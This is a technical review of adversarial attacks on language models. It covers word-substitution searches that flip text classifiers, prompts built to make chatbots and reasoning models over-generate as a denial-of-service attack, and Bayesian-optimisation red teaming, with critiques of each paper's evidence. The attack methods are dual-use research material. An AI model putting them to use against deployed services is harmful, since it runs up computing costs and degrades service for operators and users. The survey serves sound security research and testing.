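Mathai, Khare and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Black-Box Attacks On Text Classifiers Using Multi-Objective Genetic Optimization*, made closeness to the original text an objective instead of a limit. Each candidate in their search is a whole sentence, stored both before and after mutation. To create the first population, the program picks the most important words with InferSent, an embedding model. It looks up synonyms for those words, forms every combination of original and replacement words, and keeps 64 of them at random.

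The program mutates a sentence in an unusual way, by passing it through a sequence-to-sequence model trained to reproduce its input. The model's most probable output is usually the unchanged sentence, and the next four tend to differ from the input by a word or two. The program picks one of the five at random. Because the model chooses each word based on the rest of the sentence, its changes should fit the context better than entries from a synonym list. The program can instead replace words with their nearest neighbours among word vectors. In another variant, half of the population receives typing errors instead, in fewer than 10% of the words. Each error swaps two neighbouring letters or replaces a letter with one beside it on the keyboard.

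Each candidate gets three scores, all to be maximised:

- f₁ = |P(candidate) − P(original)|, the change in the victim's output probability
- f₂ = (n − k)/(n + k), for a sentence of n words with k replaced in place
- f₃ = the cosine similarity between the InferSent vectors of the two sentences

The second score is a version of the Jaccard coefficient, which divides the number of words two sentences share by the total number of words in either. Here a word counts as shared only if it is in the same position in both sentences, so replacing two words out of twenty gives 18/22, or 0.82. Crossover picks a random point and swaps the parts of two sentences that follow it, and NSGA-II selects which sentences to keep. The search runs for up to 60 generations. If each generation produces 64 new sentences, a full run takes about 3,800 queries for one text.

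Grammatical coherence, the fourth quality that Mathai and colleagues want, plays no part in this search. It enters only when the program picks one sentence from the final population, by the highest value of

f₂ · f₃ / L^1.2

where L is the sentence's loss under the language model GPT, a measure based on perplexity. This formula ignores the label, so it makes sense only for candidates that have already flipped it. Otherwise the unaltered sentence, with f₂ = f₃ = 1, would nearly always win. Nothing can dominate the unaltered sentence during the search either, and f₁ goes on rewarding candidates for confusing the classifier further after the label has flipped.

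In HydraText, Liu and colleagues (not the Liu of the chatbot studies) correct the last fault. They set the success score to 1 once the label flips and use the number of replaced words as the second objective, with semantic similarity to break ties. Of two successful candidates, the one with fewer replaced words dominates the other. The front can therefore hold only one successful sentence, so the attacker needs no formula to choose among several.

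### What the extra objectives achieved

Mathai and colleagues attacked three LSTMs, which read text as characters, words, or both. They used the SST-2 test set, which contains single sentences from film reviews, and 1,000 full IMDB reviews. They compared their attack with DeepWordBug, an earlier attack that relies on misspellings. The table gives success rates averaged over the three models.

| Attack | SST-2 | IMDB |
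| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepWordBug | 43.9% | 18.1% |
| Word changes only, nearest-neighbour mutation | 39.3% | 22.4% |
| Word changes only, sequence-to-sequence mutation | 50.3% | 27.0% |
| With typing errors, nearest-neighbour mutation | 63.3% | 35.0% |
| With typing errors, sequence-to-sequence mutation | 65.7% | 36.5% |

The sequence-to-sequence model adds 11 points on SST-2 when the attack may change only whole words, and typing errors add another 15. The attack beats DeepWordBug on the word-based LSTM only when it can also use typing errors. With word changes alone, it succeeded 47.4% of the time, compared with 52.2% for DeepWordBug. A word-based model treats a misspelt word as unknown, so one typing error has much the same effect as deleting the word.

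Mathai and colleagues' attack replaced about two words per SST-2 sentence, while DeepWordBug replaced nearly six, so its altered sentences stayed much closer to the originals. Their average language-model loss was 5.94, compared with 7.83 for DeepWordBug's. If the loss is the natural logarithm of perplexity, as is usual, the perplexities are about 380 and 2,500. Mathai and colleagues did not run their own search with a single objective, so it is unclear whether Pareto selection contributed to these results or the mutation and typing errors alone produced them.

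For the human check, 34 computer science students and researchers compared originals with altered versions and gave 831 answers. They assigned both versions the same sentiment 94% of the time and judged the meaning to be the same 85% of the time. For naturalness and grammar, the altered sentences scored 3.2 out of 5 and the originals 3.5. The 94% measures only agreement on sentiment, though the paper's abstract presents it as the share of cases in which people could not tell the two versions apart. A reader can call both sentences positive and still notice that one has been altered. The score of 3.2 is better evidence of how noticeable the changes are, although originals that score only 3.5 leave little room for the altered versions to look worse.

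### Searching for a sequence of attacks

By 2026 there were many attacks of this kind, including several for victim models that return only a label. *OASIS* (Chen, Xiao and Liang, 2026) uses NSGA-II to choose which of these attacks to run and in what order. A candidate in the search is a chain of three different attacks from a pool of seven. Each attack starts from the original text and can use whatever remains of a shared budget of 1,000 queries. The chain stops when an attack flips the label while changing at most 10% of the words and keeping a semantic similarity of at least 0.9.

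The search maximises the success rate and minimises the average share of words changed in successful attacks. It scores chains of attacks on a local copy of BERT, an older language model used here as a classifier, with 100 development samples from the film-review collection MR. Crossover keeps the first part of one chain and fills the remaining places from the other parent in order, skipping repeats. Mutation swaps two attacks or brings in a new one. A rule called TOPSIS then picks one of the 11 chains on the final front. It measures each chain's distance d⁺ from an ideal point, which combines the best success rate and the smallest change found on the front, and its distance d⁻ from the corresponding worst point. It picks the chain with the largest d⁻/(d⁺ + d⁻). Chen and colleagues then used that chain unchanged on five other victims and four other datasets.

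NSGA-II seems unnecessary for this task. Seven attacks allow 7 × 6 × 5 = 210 ordered chains of three different attacks, while the search evaluates up to 330 chains, 30 in the first population and 30 in each of 10 generations. Unless the program stored earlier scores, trying every chain once would have taken fewer evaluations. It would have required at most 21 million queries, all to the local model.

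The chosen chain had the highest success rate in all 20 combinations of victim and dataset. Its lead over the best single attack ranged from 0.3 to 15.8 points, with a median of 3.3. Eight of the leads were under two points, and the smaller leads could be noise because each rate comes from a sample of 1,000 texts. The chain is more useful when the attacker doesn't know which attack suits the victim. HQAAttack was the best single attack against most of the victims, but it succeeded only 16% to 19% of the time against Qwen2.5, a modern language model asked to classify without further training. Although the chain begins with HQAAttack, it reached 40% to 60% on Qwen2.5 because a second attack, VIWHard, worked well on that model.

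The attack can send the victim model at most 1,000 queries per text. Chen and colleagues do not give the average number used, but they show that on two datasets the chain kept its lead at every cap from 100 to 900. Some of the gains required heavier editing. On a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5 with texts from Yahoo, the chain reached a success rate of 56.5% by changing 4.4% of the words, while HQAAttack reached 55.8% by changing 2.4%.

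The comparisons meant to show the value of the search are harder to accept. A chain of the three attacks that did best individually on the local model, again starting with HQAAttack, succeeded on 49.5% of the same Yahoo texts. That is worse than HQAAttack alone, but the first attack in a chain gets the whole budget and, by the paper's description, faces the same checks, so adding two more attempts after a failure should not lower the success rate. Searching for success alone produced a chain that scored 27.3% on Yahoo but 40.8% on SST-2. That chain starts with VIWHard, which may use up most of the budget on long texts before HQAAttack runs. If so, the large drop comes from the order of the attacks on texts eight times as long as those in the search, and is little evidence for or against adding a second objective.

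### Different permitted changes make comparisons misleading

Alzantot and colleagues report 97% success on IMDB, and Mathai and colleagues report 24% for word changes alone against a word-based LSTM with about the same accuracy. The two attacks choose among different replacement words under different limits, so this gap doesn't show that the extra objectives weakened the second attack, though Liu and colleagues call it significantly inferior to single-objective attacks.

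If each of a text's W words can be kept or swapped for one of T permitted replacements, there are (T + 1)^W − 1 altered texts. For 20 words, raising T from 4 to 10 multiplies the number of candidates by about seven million. Some of the new candidates will fool the classifier even if the search is no better, and many will be worse English or mean something else. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, separated the effect of the search from that of the permitted changes by running the same searches with three sets of changes. The strictest set used close synonyms from adjusted word vectors. The other two used WordNet, a dictionary of synonyms, and HowNet, a database that links words sharing a basic unit of meaning even if they are not synonyms. Each set also had its own automatic checks on meaning and part of speech. The table shows success rates against BERT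 on 1,000 Yelp reviews, with average queries in brackets.

| Search | Close synonyms | WordNet | HowNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Words in random order | 29.9% (61) | 53.9% (118) | 72.3% (279) |
| Greedy | 39.5% (810) | 63.2% (1,480) | 93.2% (3,668) |
| Genetic (Alzantot and colleagues) | 37.6% (5,098) | 62.1% (8,257) | 89.3% (11,015) |
| Particle swarm | 47.2% (20,279) | 74.9% (28,971) | 96.6% (62,346) |

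Particle swarm, another population method, has candidates copy words from the best sentences found so far. Changing the permitted substitutes makes more difference here than changing the search. Going through the words in random order with HowNet substitutes scores 25 points higher than the search that uses the most queries does with close synonyms. Within each column, the genetic attack does slightly worse than greedy search and uses three to six times as many queries.

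Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2021), in *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting*, compared their attack with each rival using that rival's rules for which word changes are allowed. Their attack saves queries by ranking the words partly with a separate model on the attacker's computer. Against BERT on IMDB, it succeeded 71.1% of the time under the rules of Alzantot and colleagues and 98.4% under those of another attack, TextFooler. Both sets of rules draw synonyms from the same kind of word vectors and differ mainly in the checks that follow. When both attacks followed the first set, the genetic attack succeeded 66.3% of the time and used 7,945 queries on average, compared with 379 for the new attack.

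One version of HydraText uses the victim model's probabilities, and the other uses only its labels. The label-only version has higher success rates, at 93.9% against 86.1% for BERT on MR, and 96.3% against 75.0% on news articles. However, Liu and colleagues gave the probability-based version words from HowNet and the label-only version a list of synonyms, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the probabilities. The results also show that HowNet doesn't always give higher success rates, since the rates depend on how strictly an attack filters each source.

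The same doubt applies to OASIS. Its seven attacks draw replacement words from different sources. For example, VIWHard gets them from a language model and SSPAttack uses synonyms. Chen and colleagues attribute the chain's success to the different paths the attacks follow through the possible texts, but part of it may come from having more words to choose from.

### Whether fluency scores agree with readers

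Because OASIS doesn't measure fluency, it can accept text that isn't English. One text that begins "coldly are now two signs that" passed the limits on changed words and similarity. Perplexity should catch a sentence like this, but it may not rank less obvious cases as a reader would. HydraText's evaluation provides a small test of whether it does.

Liu and colleagues asked five film enthusiasts to rate MR reviews altered by three attacks on BERT, on a scale from 1 (machine-generated) to 5 (human-written). HydraText scored 3.59, the particle swarm attack 3.18, and GADe, a genetic attack that sees only labels, 2.96. HydraText also had the lowest (best) average perplexity under GPT-2, at 396 for its label-only version, but the other two were in the opposite order, with 433 for GADe and 574 for the particle swarm attack. Grammatical errors, counted by an automatic checker, matched the readers'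 ranking of those two, increasing by 1.2% with the particle swarm attack and 4.9% with GADe.

The test is too small to answer the question. The two lower ratings differ by 0.22 points, and no error bars are given. The stated sample is 400 altered reviews, but the percentages from the same survey (62.96, 66.67 and 77.78) match 17, 18 and 21 out of 27, and no whole number out of 400 gives 62.96%. Mathai and colleagues collected ratings for their own attack but not for DeepWordBug, so their study can't show whether DeepWordBug's much higher perplexity bothered readers. Both studies report only averages, but a proper answer would require comparing perplexity and ratings sentence by sentence.

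Readers gave the original sentiment to 63% of the reviews altered by GADe, 67% of those altered by particle swarm and 78% of those altered by HydraText. Other studies found higher agreement. In Alzantot and colleagues' study, 92.3% of answers matched the original sentiment, and Maheshwary and colleagues found 94% agreement on IMDB. Perplexity can't detect these changes in sentiment. For example, the particle swarm attack changed "as saccharine as it is disposable" to "as saccharine as it is convenient", which is fluent but less negative, so a classifier that labels the altered review positive may be right. If the readers' percentages hold for all the altered MR reviews, counting only those that keep their sentiment lowers the success rates of GADe and particle swarm against BERT from 89% and 85% to about 56% each.

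## Making chatbots give long and irrelevant replies

A chatbot's reply has no correct label to check, but anyone can count its length without a judge or a reference answer. Length also matters to whoever runs the chatbot, because a language model repeats its computation for every token it writes. A reply ten times as long therefore takes roughly ten times as much computation.

### Delaying the end of a reply

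Chen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *NMTSloth*, used this fact to attack translation programs. Such a program keeps writing until it produces an end token or reaches a limit set by its developers. Chen and colleagues looked up the limit for 1,400 translation models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and found that 98% had a limit between 500 and 600 tokens. Ordinary translations end long before that, so the limit matters only when something keeps the end token from appearing.

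NMTSloth uses gradients to find small changes to the input that make the end token less likely. In one example, one stray letter in a German word raised the translation time from 0.9 to 20.4 seconds. Across three translation systems, changing one character or token increased the response time by 85% to 3,153%.

*LLMEffiChecker* (Feng, Han and colleagues, 2022) extends NMTSloth to other language models. It rejects lowering the limit on output length as a remedy because genuine translations vary so much in length. In a collection of United Nations documents, half of the Russian translations of Chinese sentences had 42 tokens or more, so a limit of 42 would cut off about half of them. But the longest translation in any of the five language pairs listed had 180 tokens, so a limit of 200 would have cut off none of the translations and still reduced the worst case by more than half.

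### The unchanged conversation

Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *White-Box Multi-Objective Adversarial Attack on Dialogue Generation*, applied the idea to chatbots and added a second objective. Their attack, DGSlow, looks for small edits to the input that make a reply both longer and less accurate. As a white-box attack, it needs the victim model's gradients, but its method of combining objectives does not. Li and colleagues also sketch a black-box version.

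The chatbots under attack base each reply on a short description of the character they play (the persona), the conversation so far, and the user's latest utterance. The attacker can change only the latest utterance, because the earlier turns have already happened. If the conversation has been about fishing for six turns, replacing a word in the seventh leaves plenty of text about fishing, so the reply will probably stay on that topic.

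The results fit this explanation. Li and colleagues measured accuracy partly with BLEU, which scores a reply by how many of its words and short phrases also occur in a reference reply. On the dataset Blended Skill Talk, the chatbot DialoGPT scored 14.5 before any attack, and between 13.7 and 14.5 under four attacks designed only to reduce accuracy. But Li and colleagues did not repeat the attacks with the history removed, so they can't tell how much of this resistance comes from the history.

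They did notice that attacks which lengthened the reply also lowered its accuracy more. DGSlow therefore pursues the two together.

### Two losses and their weights

The first loss is the log-probability of the reference reply r, token by token:

L₁ = Σ log p(rₜ | r₁ … rₜ₋₁, persona, history, x′)

where x′ is the altered utterance. Lowering L₁ makes the reference reply less likely. The second loss concerns the end token:

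L₂ = Σ [ sₜ(end) − average sₜ ] + max(0, 0.7 − similarity(x, x′))

Here sₜ is the score the model gives a token at position t of its reply, before it converts scores to probabilities, and the average gives likely tokens more weight. Lowering the first part of L₂ makes the model less likely to end its reply. The second part penalizes an altered utterance if its meaning is too far from the original's.

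Each loss has its own gradient, g₁ or g₂, and the two may point in different directions. DGSlow combines them as α₁g₁ + α₂g₂, each time choosing non-negative weights that sum to 1 and make the combined vector as short as possible. Li and colleagues used this method to avoid tuning fixed weights by hand.

If the two losses have gradients g₁ = (4, 0) and g₂ = (0, 2), equal weights give the vector (2, 1). A small step against that vector lowers the first loss four times as fast as the second, since (2, 1) · (4, 0) = 8 and (2, 1) · (0, 2) = 2. The shortest combination has α₁ = 0.2 and α₂ = 0.8, which gives (0.8, 1.6). Both products are then 3.2, so the two losses fall at the same rate. If the gradients point in opposite directions, the shortest combination is zero and no small step improves both losses, so the point is called Pareto-stationary.

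This is a neat solution for an input made of continuous numbers, but DGSlow never takes the gradient step. It uses the combined gradient only to choose which words to replace, then gets the replacements from another model that uses neither loss. The altered sentence is therefore not guaranteed to reduce both losses.

### Replacing words

One round of the search runs as follows.

1. Average the entries of the combined gradient that belong to each word, and rank the words by the result. Skip words that the search has already replaced.
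2. Hide a high-ranking word and let BERT suggest 50 words that fit the gap. Use the dictionary WordNet to remove antonyms.
3. Count grammatical errors with an automatic checker and reject sentences that have more than the original. (The paper asks for fewer errors than the original, but no altered version of a correct sentence could meet that condition.)
4. Reject sentences whose embedding has a cosine similarity of 0.7 or less with the original's.
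5. Send the remaining sentences to the victim, score them, and keep two for the next round.

DGSlow replaces one word in each of five rounds, so at most five words change. In a published example, a user who had been hearing about internet chat rooms changed the subject to food. DGSlow replaced "talk" with "think" and "love" with "like". DialoGPT still answered about fish and pasta, but added a sentence about enjoying chat rooms. That subject came from the persona and the earlier conversation, which the attack had not changed.

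The score in step 5, which Li and colleagues call fitness, is

fitness = length of the reply / Σ p(rₜ)

with the same probabilities as in L₁, this time added up without logarithms. Suppose the original utterance produces a reply of 16 tokens and the probabilities of the reference tokens add up to 8. Its fitness is 16/8 = 2. An edit that doubles the reply to 32 tokens and leaves the reference as likely as before scores 32/8 = 4. Another edit leaves the reply at 16 tokens and halves the sum, for a score of 16/4 = 4. The search can't tell pure lengthening from pure inaccuracy.

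The logarithm of the ratio is log(length) − log(Σ p), a weighted sum with equal weights. DGSlow uses multiple objectives to rank words, but it selects sentences by this single score and keeps no Pareto front. An operator worried about computing costs would therefore get the same attack as one worried about nonsensical answers.

The search is meant to adapt its choice of survivors as it goes. In round t of T, it computes

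ξ = (t − 1)/(T − 1) · e^(q − 1)

where q is the average similarity of the remaining sentences to the original. If ξ is above 0.5, the search picks two sentences at random to escape dead ends. Otherwise it takes the two fittest. With the published settings, the rule has nothing to adapt to. For T = 5, the first factor takes the values 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The second factor can't exceed 1, so the first three rounds are always greedy. Step 4 keeps q above 0.7 and the second factor above 0.74, which makes ξ at least 0.55 in the fourth round and higher in the fifth. The last two rounds are therefore always random.

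### Longer, but how irrelevant?

Li and colleagues attacked three small models, DialoGPT, BART and T5, with 60 to 139 million parameters. They drew 100 conversations from each of four datasets and allowed each attack up to 2,000 queries. On Blended Skill Talk, DGSlow lengthened DialoGPT's average reply from 16 to 26 tokens and succeeded in 71.43% of cases, compared with 55.36% for NMTSloth. It also kept the utterances closer to the originals, with an average similarity of 0.90 versus 0.78 for NMTSloth.

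The lead in success rate is based on few cases. All six attacks' success rates for this model and dataset are multiples of 1/56, which suggests 40 successes against 31, out of 56. The same reasoning suggests that DGSlow led NMTSloth by 27 successes to 26 on ConvAI2, another of the datasets.

The criterion for success is also easy to meet. An attack succeeds if the altered utterance keeps a similarity to the original above 0.7 and the reply's accuracy, averaged over BLEU and two related scores, falls by more than a threshold. Li and colleagues set that threshold to zero, so any drop counts. Harmless rewording also changes replies, and some of those changes will lower overlap with the reference by chance. Their ablation, which switches parts of the attack on and off, gives an idea of how often that happens. The table shows success rates on BART.

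| Version of the search | Blended Skill Talk | PersonaChat | ConvAI2 | EmpatheticDialogues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Survivors picked at random | 30.29% | 61.21% | 30.87% | 52.46% |
| Always the longest replies | 46.29% | 85.69% | 48.99% | 86.89% |
| Longest replies, with the adaptive rule | 46.33% | 88.34% | 50.68% | 89.51% |
| The same, with the two-part fitness | 48.33% | 90.16% | 49.65% | 90.25% |
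| The same, with the two-part gradient instead | 46.29% | 92.24% | 52.39% | 92.38% |
| Full DGSlow | 48.00% | 96.55% | 56.61% | 98.36% |

The search succeeds between 30% and 61% of the time even when it ignores the replies and picks survivors at random. Most of the improvement over random selection comes from favoring long replies, which NMTSloth already did. Adding accuracy to both the gradient and the fitness raises the success rate from 89.51% to 98.36% on EmpatheticDialogues, but only from 46.33% to 48.00% on Blended Skill Talk, where the two-part fitness alone does slightly better.

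The overlap scores also make it hard to tell an irrelevant reply from a padded one. If a reply of 16 words shares four with the reference, a quarter of its words match. Adding nine words that match nothing lowers the share to 4/25, although the reply still contains everything it did before. DialoGPT's replies on Blended Skill Talk grew by a factor of 1.59, so padding alone would lower a BLEU of 14.54 to about 9.14, which matches the reported score. This calculation is rough, because BLEU also counts matching phrases and penalises short replies, but in ten of the twelve combinations of model and dataset, BLEU fell by less than the calculation predicts.

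METEOR, one of the other two scores, gives more weight to how much of the reference appears in the reply, and it fell only from 23.8 to 22.6 in the same case. DGSlow clearly makes replies longer, but the evidence that it removes relevant content is much weaker, and the study includes no human ratings that could resolve the question.

Chance successes also make the transfer results hard to interpret. Li and colleagues sent the EmpatheticDialogues utterances they had altered for each model to the other two. Between 47% and 67% of these attacks succeeded, which Li and colleagues describe as strong transfer. The rates on BART were 64% and 67%, but random selection had already reached 52%. Reply length is better evidence of transfer, since BART's average reply rose from about 15 tokens to 25 or 26 with utterances altered for the other models.

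### Doing without gradients

For a black-box version, Li and colleagues suggest measuring each word's importance with the fitness score and then replacing words greedily. The gradients are easy to replace, because finding which words matter in a ten-word utterance takes ten queries, each leaving out one word. Trying 50 replacements for a single word takes five times as many, and DGSlow already makes those queries.

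The fitness score is a bigger obstacle because computing it requires the victim's probability for every token in a reference reply that the victim did not write. This version therefore requires score access, and a service that reports probabilities only for its own replies would not be enough. With response-only access, the attacker would have to compare the text of the reply with a reference, for instance by BLEU.

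Making replies longer, without also making them irrelevant, doesn't require a multi-objective search. Feng and colleagues describe a black-box search that deletes each input token in turn and records the output length Oᵢ. The critical token is the one with the largest |Oᵢ − O|, where O is the output length for the full input. The program then tries changes to that token, including typing errors and random words from the vocabulary, and keeps the version that produces the longest output. If the target model samples its words, however, output length varies between runs, so a single query per deletion may pick out the wrong token.

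### Prompts that keep a model writing

An attacker who only wants long replies need not start from an ordinary utterance. In *Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service*, Manu, Guo and colleagues (December 2025) searched for short prompts that make a model's replies as long as possible. A denial-of-service attack makes a service unusable by exhausting its resources, traditionally by flooding a server with requests. This kind instead tries to make each request use more computation. Their benchmark compares two such attackers with simpler prompts. Both attackers have access only to the target model's output and its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens.

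The first attacker, EOGen, is a genetic algorithm. Its prompts are three to seven tokens long, all taken from an English word list. It keeps the better half of a population of 20, refills the rest by crossover and mutation, and runs for up to 500 generations, or about 10,000 queries. Each prompt receives the score

R = L − 2ℓ − 5(B − i)

where L is the length of the output, ℓ the length of the prompt, B the maximum output length and i the position of the end token. The last term disappears if the model never produces an end token.

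In effect, this weighted sum of three objectives rewards only output length. When the model stops by itself, i is practically the same as L, and the score becomes 6L − 2ℓ − 5B, where B is constant. The shortest and longest prompts differ by four tokens, which changes the score by 8 points, slightly more than the 6 points for one extra token of output. Manu and colleagues found that results on LLaMA-2 got worse when they removed the prompt-length term, and they conclude that the term stabilises the search. A term this small can hardly have that effect. A more likely explanation is that the search without it ran for only 101 generations.

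The benchmark compares models by their over-generation factor, which is the length of the output divided by the model's context window, the number of tokens it is designed to handle at once. LLaMA-2 and Phi-3 each have a window of 4,096 tokens, so an output of 8,192 tokens has a factor of 2. The benchmark lets models write up to four windows. Hosted services usually stop a model at its window or earlier, so factors above 1 mostly concern people who run a model themselves with loose settings. The factor also makes models with large windows look better. An output of 16,000 tokens has a factor of nearly 4 for LLaMA-2 but only 0.125 for a model with a window of 128,000.

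The table gives the average factor, followed by the share of outputs that reached at least two windows.

| Prompts | Phi-3 | LLaMA-2 | DeepSeek-Coder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EOGen | 1.39 (25.2%) | 0.47 (4.5%) | 0.49 (7.7%) |
| EOGen, added to an ordinary instruction | 0.74 (8.2%) | 0.58 (3.2%) | 0.59 (6.8%) |
| A plain request never to stop | 0.96 (9.4%) | 0.40 (2.1%) | 0.19 (0.9%) |
| Three to seven random words | 0.51 (5.2%) | 0.42 (4.6%) | 0.50 (5.8%) |
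| Ordinary instructions | 0.27 (1.0%) | 0.23 (0.2%) | 0.24 (1.2%) |

EOGen beats every baseline on Phi-3, although asking the model never to stop achieves more than two thirds of the same effect. On the other two models, EOGen is about as good as random words, although Manu and colleagues write that it beats every baseline on all three. These two are base models, which have learned to continue text but not to answer users, so a long continuation of a few disconnected words is hardly a malfunction.

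The search may have achieved so little on LLaMA-2 because it kept prompts that had produced a long output only by chance. EOGen scores each prompt on a single output and stores any prompt whose output exceeds 8,192 tokens, or two of LLaMA-2's context windows. The final test seems to have used these stored prompts, each of which had reached two windows once. When Manu and colleagues ran each prompt ten more times, LLaMA-2 reached two windows in only 4.5% of the runs, about the same as with random words.

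The second attacker, RL-GOAL, uses reinforcement learning to train a small network against LLaMA-2. The network learns to write up to 64 tokens that follow a harmless opening. The limit on output length rises in steps during training and reaches its maximum only after 35,000 episodes. Each episode takes at least one query, so RL-GOAL needs several times as many queries as EOGen. After training, Manu and colleagues tested it in 1,000 runs per model.

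On LLaMA-2, the average factor rose from 0.36 without added tokens to 2.04 with tokens from the trained attacker. Random tokens raised it to 0.91, so training accounts for about two thirds of the increase. Training also accounts for nearly all of the outputs that reached two windows. The share was 36.0% with the trained attacker, compared with 3.4% with random tokens and 3.1% with none.

The attack also transferred to other models. Phi-3 averaged 2.70 and ran to the maximum length without an end token in 46% of runs. The most resistant model, a larger LLaMA-2 trained for conversation, averaged 0.50 and never reached the maximum length. It differs from the practice victim in both size and training, so either could explain its resistance. Manu and colleagues tested no models with at least 30 billion parameters or context windows of at least 32,000 tokens.

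### Reasoning models and the cost of serving them

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, often at great length, and the service has to compute those tokens too. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) attacked several such models through their public interfaces in *ThinkTrap*, presented at a security conference in February 2026. This is a different Li from the one behind DGSlow. The attack's only objective is the number of output tokens.

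Text can't be changed by small amounts, so ThinkTrap searches over a list of 20 numbers instead. A fixed random matrix turns the list into vectors for 20 tokens, and the program replaces each vector with the nearest token in an open model's vocabulary. It then sends the resulting string to the victim and counts the output tokens. A method called CMA-ES adjusts the 20 numbers by drawing a batch of candidates from a probability distribution, then shifting and reshaping the distribution around the ones that gave the longest outputs. The process does not favour readable prompts.

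The tests covered eight models from mid-2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, with output limited to 4,096 tokens. On four models, Li and colleagues reached the limit using no more than 10,000 output tokens for the whole search. At the prices of the time, that cost about 2 cents for R1 and 10 cents for Gemini. The other four needed up to 100,000 tokens. The deletion method from LLMEffiChecker and an older genetic attack mostly needed more tokens, although the genetic attack did better on the small model Llama 3.2 when the search could use very few tokens.

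It isn't clear how much the search contributes when the budget is 10,000 tokens. One successful output uses 4,096 of them. If the other outputs average 500 tokens, the rest leaves room for about a dozen attempts, which is too few for CMA-ES to improve its search much. Li and colleagues did not compare the search with random strings of 20 tokens, and Manu and colleagues' results show why that comparison is needed. An output of 4,096 tokens is not unusual for a reasoning model working on a hard problem, so reaching the limit doesn't show that the model would have gone on forever.

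Li and colleagues measured the effect on a service by attacking only their own servers. They ran a model with 8 billion parameters on four older consumer graphics cards, allowed it up to 32,768 tokens per reply, and sent it ten prepared prompts a minute. Unfinished replies piled up in memory, and requests began to fail after about 80 prompts. Limiting replies to 1,024 tokens made almost no difference. The server still slowed down at 256 tokens and handled the load only at 128, which is too short for most uses.

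Li and colleagues conclude that length limits can't solve the problem. But ten 256-token replies a minute come to about 43 tokens a second, the same load that ten ordinary users would create by asking for a paragraph each. A server that slows down under that load is too weak for its job even without an attacker. Their test on larger hardware is more informative. They ran a 70-billion-parameter model on eight data-centre chips, again with ten prompts a minute, and the service also collapsed unless they protected it.

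Li and colleagues tried two protections on that server. One cut off replies that contained too many repeated four-token sequences. It helped little because the long outputs rephrased their content instead of repeating it word for word. The checking also slowed every reply. The other protection sent each request to the back of the queue after a fixed number of tokens, such as 1,024. This kept the service running against a single attacker, but users with legitimately long tasks had to wait longer. The researchers expect that several attackers at once could still clog the queue.

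An attacker who pays by the token also pays for the long replies, which makes the attack less attractive, but a company with a free chatbot on its website pays for every visitor's replies. At Gemini's mid-2025 price of $10 per million output tokens, a reply of 32,768 tokens costs 33 cents, so ten a minute would cost nearly $200 an hour. A spending limit for each user would contain that loss even if the company never identified the prompts responsible.

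Attackers can't reuse the same prompts on every model. Prompts made for an 8-billion-parameter Llama trained on DeepSeek R1's outputs produced fewer than 800 tokens on other Llama models, and usually on four unrelated models as well. On other models trained on R1's outputs, many replies exceeded 4,096 tokens. Li and colleagues infer that the weakness comes from the shared training data. However, the R1-trained models are all reasoning models, which write at length about almost anything, and the comparison doesn't include the length of their replies to ordinary prompts.

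## Finding varied failures with few queries, in chatbots and image generators

A genetic algorithm must query the victim model to score each candidate, including those it then discards. Bayesian optimisation tries to avoid these wasted queries by adding a predictive model, a small statistical model on the tester's own computer that predicts the score of an untried input from the scores of inputs already tried. The tester then sends the victim model only the inputs that look worth testing.

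In *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) used Bayesian optimization for red teaming, which means deliberately provoking a system's failures to find them before users do. They wanted to find as many failures as possible, and varied ones, with a fixed number of queries. They had access only to the system's responses. A classifier gave scores from −1 to 1, and any score above 0 counted as a failure.

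### Guessing the score before asking

The predictive model is a Gaussian process. It treats the scores of all inputs as random variables that are more strongly correlated the closer the inputs are in embedding space. For each untried input, it gives a mean, which is the best guess at the score, and a standard deviation, which measures how uncertain that guess is.

The formulas are short when there is only one past result. Let m and s be the mean and deviation before any testing, y the score of the tested input, and ρ its correlation with the untried one. Then

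mean = m + ρ(y − m) and deviation = s√(1 − ρ²)

Suppose m = −0.6 and s = 0.4, and one question scored 0.5. The predicted score for a close paraphrase with ρ = 0.8 then has a mean of 0.28 and a deviation of 0.24. For an unrelated question with ρ = 0.1, the mean is −0.49 and the deviation is 0.40, so we have learned almost nothing about it from the test.

An acquisition rule turns these predictions into a choice of the next input. Lee and colleagues use expected improvement, the average amount by which an input would beat a reference score b, counting zero whenever it falls short. For a mean μ and deviation σ it is

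EI = (μ − b) · Φ(z) + σ · φ(z), with z = (μ − b)/σ

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at z and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of z. Normally b is the best score so far. Say that is 0.5, and compare two candidates:

- mean 0.45, deviation 0.05: z = −1, and EI = −0.05 × 0.159 + 0.05 × 0.242 ≈ 0.004
- mean 0.35, deviation 0.30: z = −0.5, and EI = −0.15 × 0.309 + 0.30 × 0.352 ≈ 0.059

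The search tries the second candidate before the first, despite its lower predicted score, because it has a fair chance of scoring well above 0.5. The first candidate will almost certainly score near 0.45, which would be no improvement.

This order suits someone who wants the single worst failure, but a red team wants many failures. Lee and colleagues therefore count every past score above 0 as 0 when they set b. If we ignore diversity and set b = 0, the two values become 0.45 and about 0.37, so the near-certain failure is tried first.

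### A pool of things people might type

The search can't compute expected improvement for every possible sentence, so it starts from a pool of user inputs. Some pools came from recorded conversations, such as the 116,000 utterances of ConvAI2. Others consisted of questions to ask someone, written by a language model. The model Bloom, for example, wrote a million. Using a pool also keeps the inputs readable without a fluency objective.

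1. Send 50 random inputs from the pool to the victim and score the replies.
2. Fit the Gaussian process to the results so far, or to 1,000 well-spread ones if there are more. (The fitting time grows with the cube of the number of results, so using 20,000 would take 8,000 times as long.)
3. Compute the expected improvement of the untried inputs, take the 200 best, and pick ten of these that the model considers only weakly related to each other.
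4. Send the ten to the victim, score the replies, and go back to step 2 until the budget is gone.

Diversity enters through Self-BLEU, which applies the BLEU overlap score within a set, comparing each text with all the others and averaging. A low value means that the texts share little wording. The search maximises

L(u) = f(u) − λ · Self-BLEU(u together with the failures found so far)

where f(u) is the judge's score for the victim's reply to input u. Only f costs a query. The tester can compute the penalty exactly, so it simply lowers the predicted mean and leaves the deviation alone.

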